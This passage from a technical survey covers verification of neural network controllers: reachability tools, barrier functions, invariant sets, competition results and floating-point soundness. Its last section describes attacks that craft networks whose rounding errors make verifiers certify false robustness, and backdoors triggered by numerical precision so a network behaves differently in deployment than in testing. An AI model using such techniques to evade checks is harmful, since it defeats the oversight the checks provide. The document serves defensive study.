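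The second problem is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 25 neurons. OVERT took 79 seconds for 15 steps, and dReal about 3.5 hours. NNV was tracking nearly two million separate regions by the eighth step and ran out of time. Sidrane and colleagues had to adapt dReal and NNV to these problems, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to those tools.

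For the pendulum, the last query contains 25 copies of the network, or 1,250 ReLUs. Gurobi solved it in just over a minute, so unrolling is not always as slow as Aurora's five steps suggest. But the proof covers only 2.5 seconds of motion and doesn't rule out a later violation. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), a more recent method in this line, encloses each of the plant's transition functions in a region with flat sides, but it also covers only a fixed number of time steps.

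With OVERT, Sidrane and colleagues used enough linear pieces to keep the plant's relative error below 2%, and found that adding more did not immediately make the problem harder. Solving time depended much more on the cases that came from the network. If this holds generally, incremental linearization would save little by adding lemmas about the plant only where a counterexample needs them, and most of the possible savings would be in the network.

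There appears to be no published test of incremental linearization with IC3 on a neural controller with a nonlinear plant. A useful test would refine both the ReLUs and the products on demand, because nuXmv failed on policies with only 32 ReLUs when the encoding made every ReLU exact from the start.

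## Which methods verify learned controllers now, and what do they keep of this one?

Most current tools for learned controllers don't search for an invariant. Some follow the control loop for a fixed number of steps, as OVERT does, and so don't need one. Others prove safety for unlimited time but start from a candidate invariant that people or a training procedure supply. Both groups need to bound a network's output quickly, and they keep much of the earlier method for this. They begin with loose linear bounds and tighten them only where a proof fails.

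### Following the set of reachable states

A reachability tool takes the whole set of initial states and computes a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats the computation on the new set until it reaches the end time. If none of the sets contains a bad state, the loop is safe up to that time.

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes. One is the zonotope, the image of a box under a linear map (in the plane, a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equal in length). Another is the Taylor model, a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. Every enclosure includes some states that the loop can't reach, and tools carry these into the next step as if they were reachable.

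The running example, x' = 3x + u, shows how fast this error can grow. For x between −1 and 1, 3x lies between −3 and 3 and u between −2.5 and 2.5. Adding the two ranges gives −5.5 to 5.5, although the true next state is between −0.5 and 0.5. The sum is too wide because it includes cases where 3x and u are both large and positive, but u is negative whenever x is positive. After ten such steps, the range is about −25 million to 25 million.

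Bounds that keep the dependence of u on x are much tighter. The triangle relaxation limits the next state to between -1.25 and 1.25. But the range still grows by 25% per step, so after ten steps it extends to 9.3 in either direction, while the true limit has shrunk to 0.001.

How much splitting the initial set helps depends on where it is split. Splitting at 0 removes the error at every step, because x keeps its sign and both neurons stay in known phases. If the pieces are instead [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], the outer two are exact, but the middle one grows by 25% per step and passes the limit of 1 at the fourth step. A middle piece of [−0.01, 0.01] passes it at the 21st step, so a narrower middle piece delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

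The same three pieces are enough for a proof by induction. The next state has magnitude at most 0.625 from the middle piece and at most 0.5 from the outer pieces, so every step from the safe set stays in it. This proves the property for unlimited time. A reachability tool could prove this by checking whether a new set lies inside the sets it has already computed, but the check isn't needed when the problem has an end time, as all the standard benchmarks do.

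### What the reachability tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, with a category for neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in that category in 2026, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The controlled systems follow differential equations, and in most benchmarks the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between.

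CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are zonotopes with curved sides. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, solves a different problem because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously. It found a violation for the single pendulum, which the other three tools proved safe.

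The next table shows some of the harder benchmarks, along with cruise control as an easier one. Times are for successful proofs.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
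| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller initial set | not proved | not proved |

CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved 14 instances and found violations in seven. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues call these networks fairly simple compared with some that tools can verify in isolation.

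The failures are consistent with the explanation that errors grow. The cart and pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that such frequent steps make the enclosures too loose. CORA completed the proof only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from an initial set a hundredth as wide in each of the six variables that vary.

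For the spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit in the specification, but that can't be the whole explanation. CORA's reachable sets don't depend on the specification, and they "explode" over time even though simulated runs look stable.

When a proof fails, verifiers usually split the initial set. CROWN-Reach split it into 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard navigation controller. CORA can also refine its bounds on individual neurons. To find violations, CORA simulates random runs and then rigorously encloses any unsafe run it finds, whereas CEGAR derives violations from the abstraction.

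The training method made more difference than any of this. The robust navigation controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard controller.

Progress from year to year has been modest. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, report results for five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. All but NNV returned in 2026, with essentially the same verdicts. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

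### Barrier functions

The second approach avoids the accumulation of errors by checking only single steps. It needs a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every initial state.
- B(x) < 0 in every bad state.
- If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x') ≥ 0 for every successor x'.

The formula B(x) ≥ 0 is then an inductive invariant that implies the property, so a barrier function is another way of writing the invariant that IC3 searches for. A common stronger form of the third condition, B(x') ≥ (1 − γ)B(x) for a fixed γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1, also limits how quickly the state can approach the boundary.

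B is often a neural network itself. In the running example it can be 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. The third condition holds because B(x') = 1 − 0.5|x|, which is at least 0.5 inside the safe set. Even in this example, the query involves three networks, which are B at the current state, the controller, and B at the next state.

Continuous time has no next state, so the third condition concerns the rate at which B changes. It requires dB/dt + αB ≥ 0 for some positive α, so B can't be falling when it reaches 0. A control barrier function requires only that some permitted action satisfy this condition in each state where B ≥ 0. It therefore proves that the plant can be kept safe, but a learned controller is safe only if it outputs such actions or a filter corrects it when it doesn't.

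In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check the continuous-time conditions with linear bounds. The rate dB/dt is the gradient of B multiplied by the plant's velocity, so they extend bound propagation from a network's output to its gradient. They bound the plant with a linear approximation that has a proven error bound, and the products of gradient and velocity with the McCormick envelope.

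The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex, it tries to prove the conditions using the pessimistic bounds, then tries to prove a violation using the optimistic ones. If both attempts fail, it cuts the simplex across its longest edge and tries again on the two halves. Most cuts occur where B or the left-hand side of the condition is close to 0, while large simplices suffice elsewhere.

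Vertovec and colleagues tested six barrier functions with tanh activations on a desktop computer with an older graphics card. They also ran dReal on the same networks where possible.

| Hidden layers | Time | Simplices examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | ran out of time |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | ran out of time |
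| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

All six proofs succeeded. The largest network was not the slowest to verify, because the number of simplices varied far more than the time per simplex. The 512-neuron network took about 16 milliseconds per simplex, while the last network in the table took less than one millisecond but needed more than 300 times as many simplices. For these small systems, the margin in the conditions and the shape of the problem probably affect verification time more than the size of the network does.

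### Retraining after a counterexample

Splitting removes only false alarms. If the verifier finds a real violation of the third condition, the proposed function is wrong and is usually retrained with the violation added to its training examples.

In Bradley's example, where x grows by 1 and y grows by x, suppose training proposes B = y − 1. The verifier returns the state x = −1, y = 1, where B = 0, and its successor x = 0, y = 0, where B = −1. The successor is a bad state, so B must stay negative there, and retraining must make B negative at the first state too. The smaller of x and y − 1, for example, does so, and a network with a single ReLU can compute it as x − ReLU(x − y + 1). This function meets all three conditions, and B ≥ 0 now means x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, the invariant that predicate abstraction also found.

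Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use this kind of loop to train an abstraction of the plant instead of a barrier function. A learner fits a ReLU network to the plant's equations at sample states. An SMT solver searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds a chosen limit. If it finds one, the learner adds that state and others nearby to its samples and trains again. If it finds none, the network, with a disturbance of up to that limit added, can reproduce all of the plant's behavior there. Abate and colleagues apply a reachability tool to this simpler system, so their safety proofs still cover only a limited time.

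A counterexample is less useful here than in incremental linearization, where it produces a lemma that remains true and excludes the same error in every later query. Retraining changes all the network's weights, so correcting B in one place can make it wrong in another, and the loop may never end.

Retraining also can't reveal that the system is unsafe. If the run in Bradley's example could reach x = −1, y = 1, no function would meet all three conditions, so retraining would continue without succeeding. IC3 would trace that state back to an initial state and report the violation, whereas a training loop needs a separate search to find real violations.

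### Finding an invariant by elimination

Some recent methods find an invariant automatically by starting with all the safe states and removing those from which the system can't stay safe. They compute a controlled invariant set, a set S in which every state has some permitted action that keeps the system in S.

A variant of the running example shows the procedure. The plant is still x' = 3x + u, but the controller can choose any u between −1 and 1. It can keep the next state between −1 and 1 only if 3|x| − 1 ≤ 1, so |x| can be at most 2/3. The next state must then also be within 2/3 of zero, which lowers the bound on |x| to 5/9. Repeating the step lowers it to 14/27, and so on. The bounds approach 0.5 but never reach it.

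Dividing the interval into boxes of width 0.1 makes the process end. The first round keeps only the boxes between −0.6 and 0.6, the second keeps those between −0.5 and 0.5, and the third removes nothing. A coarser or badly placed grid would give a smaller set, but any set that a full round leaves unchanged is invariant.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, apply this idea to plants described by a ReLU network. To decide whether a box can return to the current set, they use interval bounds and mixed-integer optimization, which treats each ReLU as a yes-or-no choice. The process always ends because the grid has finitely many boxes. A second controller can then plan with the resulting set as a constraint, so that it always has a permitted action.

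*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) replaces the optimization with linear bounds and allows other activations. For each box, the method encloses the next state in a region whose limits depend linearly on the action. As the action varies, whether the region fits inside the current set can change only when one of its limits crosses the edge of a box. These crossings divide the possible actions into finitely many groups, and testing one action from each group is enough. If no action works, the method halves the box and tries again, discarding any box that still fails at the minimum width.

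Ye and colleagues' first example is a lane-keeping model with two state variables and a network of 12 hidden neurons. The computation took less than four seconds with up to 1,024 divisions per dimension. The second example, also with two state variables, is a vehicle in a turbulent flow described by a tanh network with three layers of 256 neurons. This computation took 80 seconds with 1,024 divisions per dimension and 2,056 seconds with 4,096. They also compute which states no controller could keep safe, and the undecided region between the two sets shrinks as the boxes get smaller.

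In both papers, the network is part of the plant, and the action is not fixed by a controller. To verify a given controller, one would test only the action it chooses in each state. The greater obstacle is dimension, because a grid with 4,096 divisions per dimension has about 17 million boxes in two dimensions and 280 trillion in four. The method needs fewer boxes because it keeps them large wherever it can. But it still describes the invariant box by box, and slanted boundaries need many boxes, as they did for policy predicate abstraction.

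### One cycle of bounding and splitting

Checking a proposed invariant for a discrete-time loop reduces to queries about single steps. The most successful tools for these queries combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound, as GenBaB does.

In the running example, one query is whether x' can exceed 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The output of the combined network is

x' = 3x − 2.5r₁ + 2.5r₂

Bound propagation works backwards from this expression and replaces each neuron by a line. An upper bound on x' needs a lower line for r₁, because r₁ has a negative weight, and an upper line for r₂. The upper line is the edge of the triangle, r₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. For the lower line, r₁ ≥ λx is true for any λ between 0 and 1. Substituting both gives

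x' ≤ (1.75 − 2.5λ)x + 1.25

For x between −1 and 1, the largest value of the right-hand side is 1.25 + |1.75 − 2.5λ|. This is 3 when λ = 0 and 2 when λ = 1, but it falls to 1.25 when λ = 0.7, because the x term disappears. α,β-CROWN chooses such slopes, the α in its name, by gradient ascent. Here it would match the best bound that linear programming can get from the triangles. Its arithmetic is also much simpler, and a graphics card can do it for thousands of regions at once.

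Since 1.25 is more than 1, the tool has to split. Fixing the phase of the first neuron divides the interval at 0, and x' = 0.5x on both sides. The upper bounds on x' become 0.5 for x ≥ 0 and 0 for x ≤ 0, so one split finishes the query. In a larger network, the tool would repeat the cycle on any part it had not yet proved.

These tools usually choose what to refine by estimating which split would improve the bound most, whereas CEGAR uses a spurious counterexample, a violation that the relaxation allows but the real network doesn't. The tools normally search for violations by running an attack on the real network, so they don't need to examine spurious ones.

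### Results from the network verification competition

VNN-COMP compares tools on queries about neural networks, giving every team hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools took part in 2025, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT is the closest to the SMT approach, because it learns from conflicts between phase choices and uses bounds on the network to detect them.

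*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 queries. α,β-CROWN again came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck was new, and its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months. SuperSimple, a baseline that uses an attack and optimized linear bounds but never splits, came ninth. Its rank doesn't measure the value of splitting very well, because it attempted every benchmark and some lower-ranked tools attempted only half.

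The ranking gives every benchmark equal weight, and most of them concern images or other uses outside control. A high place is therefore only indirect evidence about controllers. Three of the 2026 benchmarks are particularly close to the one-step queries in this approach:

- Cersyve has 12 networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each combines a learned safety certificate with the controller and the plant, and the tool must prove that the certificate excludes all bad states and that no step leaves the certified set. The query covers the whole state space instead of a small region around one input.
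- LSNC-ReLU has 80 queries about a flying quadrotor with six state variables. They concern a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every run and so proves that the system settles down as well as that it stays within a region.
- LinearizeNN has 60 queries about a controller that steers an aircraft on a taxiway. Each asks whether the network stays within a fixed distance of a linear function in one part of the state space.

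A positive answer in LinearizeNN is a guarded linear lemma about a whole network, and lemmas of this kind could go into T. People chose the regions and linear functions beforehand, whereas incremental linearization would derive them from counterexamples.

The quadrotor model in LSNC-ReLU is itself a ReLU network that approximates the real equations. A property proved for that network is guaranteed to hold for the equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error, as the solver in *Neural Abstractions* does.

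Work on these queries is also improving the tools. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported cutting the running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half with a new way of discarding parts of a region that are already proved. The competition's input format introduced in 2026 lets one query include several networks and use the same network more than once. A barrier condition needs both, since it applies B before and after the step. With the old format, people had to merge everything into one network first, as the Cersyve team did.

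### What remains of the original method

The approaches differ from incremental linearization mainly in where the invariant comes from.

| Approach | Time covered | Source of the invariant | Response to a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental linearization with IC3 | Unlimited | IC3 builds it | Add a lemma or a predicate |
| Reachability | Usually limited | None needed | Split the initial set or tighten the enclosures |
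| Barrier function | Unlimited | People or training | Split the region, or retrain if the violation is real |
| Elimination of boxes | Unlimited | What remains of the safe set | Halve the box, and discard it if it is too small |
| Bound propagation with branch-and-bound | One step | The user supplies it | Split a neuron or the input region |

Current methods have largely separated CEGAR's refinement on demand from its learning from counterexamples. Branch-and-bound refines a loose linear abstraction but mostly doesn't use the spurious counterexamples that the abstraction produces. Training loops use counterexamples to change the proposed invariant, not the abstraction. Branch-and-bound also usually discards its splits between queries, whereas incremental linearization accumulates lemmas.

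None of these methods keeps the model checker that builds the invariant from I, T and P alone. Box elimination comes closest, but its published examples with neural networks have two state variables. The certificate benchmarks have up to six, but someone has to choose the form of the certificate and train it. Reachability has handled 12, but the quadrotor proof covers only five seconds.

A branch-and-bound tool would be a natural choice for answering the queries IC3 makes while searching for the invariant, but IC3 also needs explanations it can generalize. The competition requires tools to give only a yes or no and, where there is a violation, an input that causes it.

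## Does a proof over the real numbers cover the controller that runs?

Every proof so far has treated the network's weights and outputs as real numbers. Computers store most real numbers only approximately, so the verifier may make rounding errors and reach a wrong verdict. The controller also makes rounding errors when it runs, which means it isn't quite the network that the verifier checked.

### Exact fractions or rounded numbers

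The linear solvers behind incremental linearization avoid the first problem by computing with exact fractions. Their proofs are correct over the reals, but trained weights produce long fractions. Networks usually store weights in float32, a format with 24 significant binary digits (about seven decimal digits). The float32 number closest to 0.1 is 13421773/134217728, and its square is 180143990463529/18014398509481984. Solving 100 linear equations can involve multiplying 100 such weights together, so a single value may need more than 700 digits. The solver can use shorter, rounded numbers in a tangent lemma, but it can't round the weights without changing the network.

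The certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) needs an upper bound on how much each layer can stretch its input. Computing this bound with exact fractions took tens of hours for the first layer of one image classifier. Doing most of the arithmetic in float64, which has 53 binary digits of precision, and adding a proved bound on the error reduced this to minutes. With a further shortcut, the whole network took 19.5 seconds, and the results were almost identical.

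Most network verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits and computes 1000 + 1 − 1000. The first sum, 1001, rounds to 1000, so the result is 0 instead of 1. A verifier that uses this arithmetic to check whether ReLU(1000 + 1 − 1000) can exceed 0.5 will wrongly report that it cannot. Float64 keeps about 16 decimal digits, but the same error occurs with 10¹⁷ in place of 1000.

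The second problem would remain even with an exact verifier, because the controller's software also rounds. Its result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1000 + 1 − 1000 gives 0, but 1000 − 1000 + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Software for neural networks often splits long sums across processors and adds the parts in whatever order is fastest. *TAO* (2025) lists other sources of variation, including scheduling and the merging of several operations into one, and notes that removing them reduces performance and takes engineering effort. The same state can therefore lead to slightly different actions on two computers, or on one computer at different times. The formula T allows only one action per state, so it may exclude steps that the real loop can take.

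### False proofs that attacks have exposed

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's results. They attacked MIPVerify, which is supposed to decide every query about a ReLU network correctly. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change to its pixels would alter the classification. Then they took the changed image that came closest to being classified differently and added random noise of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel until the real network gave a different answer.

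Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same networks, and their attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The most vulnerable implementation, which used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, failed on 32 of 64 images. The bound-propagation method CROWN has looser bounds and could not prove any of the dimmed MNIST images robust, so it made no false claims about them. But Jia and Rinard also built a network with a neuron that is inactive over the reals by a small margin. CROWN proved that this neuron stays inactive, but rounding activated it in all five implementations.

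Those images were chosen to lie very close to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) produced much larger errors by designing the network itself. One of its neurons computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is about 10¹⁷. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, while the solver inside MIPVerify gets 0. They used this neuron as a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so it reads a 3 as a 4. MIPVerify reported that small changes could fool the network on 4.38% of test images, the same as without the switch, but the correct figure was 100%.

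A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, but 20 successive weights of about 7 have nearly the same effect. Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification, so that the two large numbers no longer cancel. This permanently disables the switch about half the time. In the remaining cases, MIPVerify found the problem on 98.3% of test images. The defense works against this attack but doesn't make the verifier reliable in general.

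Murray attacked a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions, so only the network's arithmetic was rounded. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found no false certificates for test images at the usual size of pixel change. He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing over the reals, but it increases the rounding error in float32 about a millionfold. The certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of them were false. For a CIFAR-10 classifier altered in the same way, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

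Murray also describes recent backdoors that are triggered by the order of summation or the computer's numerical precision instead of the input. A network with such a backdoor can behave well on the computer used for testing but differently on the one where it is deployed.

### Making the verifier's answer reliable

Outward rounding keeps a verifier from excluding the correct value by mistake. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three significant digits, 1000 + 1 then lies between 1000 and 1010, and subtracting 1000 leaves a range from 0 to 10. This range includes the correct value, 1, but is too wide to prove, for instance, that the result is below 5. The verifier PyRAT maintains floating-point soundness, according to Kaulen and colleagues, while α,β-CROWN runs in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

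Another solution is to use a fast verifier that may make errors, but require it to produce a proof that a simpler program can check. For linear inequalities, the proof can be a list of multipliers. In the running example, suppose the verifier outputs the bound x' ≤ 1 for x between 0 and 1. On this interval, r₁ − x = 0 and r₂ = 0. Adding 2.5 times the first equation and −2.5 times the second to x' = 3x − 2.5r₁ + 2.5r₂ gives x' = 0.5x. Since x ≤ 1, x' is at most 0.5, so the bound holds.

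The multipliers don't have to be perfect. If rounding changes the first one to 2.4999, the sum becomes x' = 0.5001x − 0.0001r₁. Since r₁ ≥ 0, this still proves that x' ≤ 0.5001. The search can therefore use floating point as long as the final check uses exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes. The check is also fast. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that its running time is linear in the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. But a network with many case splits needs a list of multipliers for each case, so the whole proof can become very long.

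*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes its proofs in a standard format. An independent program, Carcara, then checks them in exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs were valid, and most of the exceptions were in Cersyve, the benchmark of learned safety certificates for controllers. On 16 processor cores, PICID reported ten of Cersyve's 20 queries safe. Six of those ten proofs were valid, two had gaps and two were wrong. In one case, PICID had missed a violation that Marabou found, and the gap in the proof showed where the error might be. The sample is small, but these queries are the most like the induction checks in this approach.

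Proofs make verification slower. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, PICID proved 110 of 180 queries safe in an average of 618 seconds each, and checking a proof took another 1,014 seconds on average. NeuralSAT proved 135 in 76 seconds each, but its proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic. In a preliminary test, the general SMT solver cvc5 solved none of the ACAS Xu queries within two hours. PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs don't cover the simplifications it makes before the search. The proof checker Carcara has no formal proof of its own correctness. According to Isac and colleagues, the only network proof checker with one is limited to small networks.

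An inductive invariant is most of the certificate for a closed loop. A checker only has to confirm that the invariant is inductive and implies the property, however it was found. If the proof uses an abstraction, the checker also needs a proof that the abstraction allows every behavior of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) divides proofs about simplified networks into the same two parts. For incremental linearization, the proof about the abstraction is easy because each tangent lemma follows from expanding (x − a)(y − b).

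But a perfect certificate over the reals still says nothing about the rounding in the deployed controller.

### Including the deployed network's rounding

One could verify the deployed arithmetic directly. Some tools translate a network into C and pass it to a program verifier that models floating-point numbers. Murray reports that these verifiers solved few instances of a benchmark whose largest network has 170,000 parameters. A controller with six inputs, one output and two hidden layers of 64 neurons has fewer than 5,000, so these verifiers may be able to handle it. But Zombori and colleagues point out that such a proof covers only one implementation, unless the verifier considers every order in which the hardware might add the numbers.

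Quantization can make the order of addition irrelevant. Suppose all activations and weights are multiples of 0.01, so every product is a multiple of 0.0001. If the total rounding error of a sum is always below 0.00005, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 gives the exact answer in any order. Jia and Rinard suggest this method but note that researchers have studied the training and verification of quantized networks much less. Quantization also changes the controller, so a proof for the original weights no longer applies.

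A third option is to keep the proof over the reals and leave a safety margin for rounding. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing a small margin without proof, for example by verifying pixel changes up to 0.1 and claiming safety up to 0.09999. An unusual network can have rounding errors far larger than that margin. The margin has to exceed a proved bound on the rounding error, and Murray shows how to compute such a bound layer by layer.

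Let D be a bound on how far rounding has moved a layer's output from its true value. The input starts with D = 0. Each layer multiplies the old D by slightly more than the most that the layer can stretch a vector, and then adds the new rounding error. In float32, ignoring biases and some tiny terms, the new error is at most about

(n + 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · s · r

Here n is the number of inputs to each neuron, s is the most that the layer could stretch a vector if all its weights were positive, and r is the largest possible size of the layer's input. The bound holds for any order of addition, provided no number becomes too large for the format. Murray's procedure checks this condition at every layer.

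The same analysis shows when the margin becomes too large to be useful. For Murray's MNIST classifier, the margin only slightly reduced the share of test images that were both correctly classified and proved robust, from 95.40% to 95.17%. For CIFAR-10, the share fell from 35.95% to 16.96%. Also running the network in float64 and measuring the actual difference raised it to 27.52%. In float16, which has only 11 binary digits of precision, the method could not prove any image robust.

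GPUPoly instead adds a rounding error to each operation. It fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10, even though Murray counted only part of its float32 error. Neither tool lost any proofs in float64. Most controllers are small, so running them in float64 may be the easiest way to keep the margin small.

### Adding the margin to an invariant

In the running example, x is between −1 and 1. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, so it can stretch its input by a factor of √2, and D becomes 2√2 · 2⁻²⁴. The output layer can stretch its input by a factor of 2.5√2, which increases the first layer's error to 10 · 2⁻²⁴. It also adds a new error of 15 · 2⁻²⁴, so the total bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The true maximum is a tenth of this, because only the multiplication by 2.5 rounds.

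Murray's theorem assumes that the input is already a float32 number. The state of a plant usually isn't, and converting it can change the action by another 2.5 · 2⁻²⁴. A bound of E = 2 × 10⁻⁶ covers both errors. T then gets an extra variable e for the rounding error:

x' = 3x + u + e, with −E ≤ e ≤ E

The ideal controller gives 3x + u = 0.5x, so from any state in the safe set the next state has magnitude at most 0.500002. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore still inductive, and the proof now covers the deployed controller. E depends on the size of the input, so it needs a guard in T, as the upper edge of the triangle relaxation does. The same E is enough for any number of steps, whereas a reachability tool has to widen its sets by E at every step.

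The method fails if the invariant has no room for the error. If the output weights are −2 and 2 instead of −2.5 and 2.5, the ideal loop is x' = x, and the interval is still inductive over the reals. Adding the error makes the loop x' = x + e, and a step from x = 1 can leave the interval however small E is. A larger interval doesn't help, because small errors in the same direction can eventually carry the state out of any interval. IC3 can accept an invariant with no room for error if it passes the checks, so e should be in T before the search begins.

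For other plants, suppose that an error of e in the action moves the next state by at most M|e|. The ideal next state must then lie at least ME inside the invariant. If a barrier function B changes by at most K per unit of distance, it is enough to prove that B(x') ≥ KME for the ideal next state x' whenever B(x) ≥ 0. In the running example, where B = 1 − |x| and K = M = 1, B(x') is at least 0.5, far more than the 0.000002 required.

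Murray's bound applies only to activations that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU. Sigmoid and tanh would need an extra error term in every layer. The bound also assumes standard floating-point arithmetic, so it doesn't cover special hardware or merged operations that round differently.
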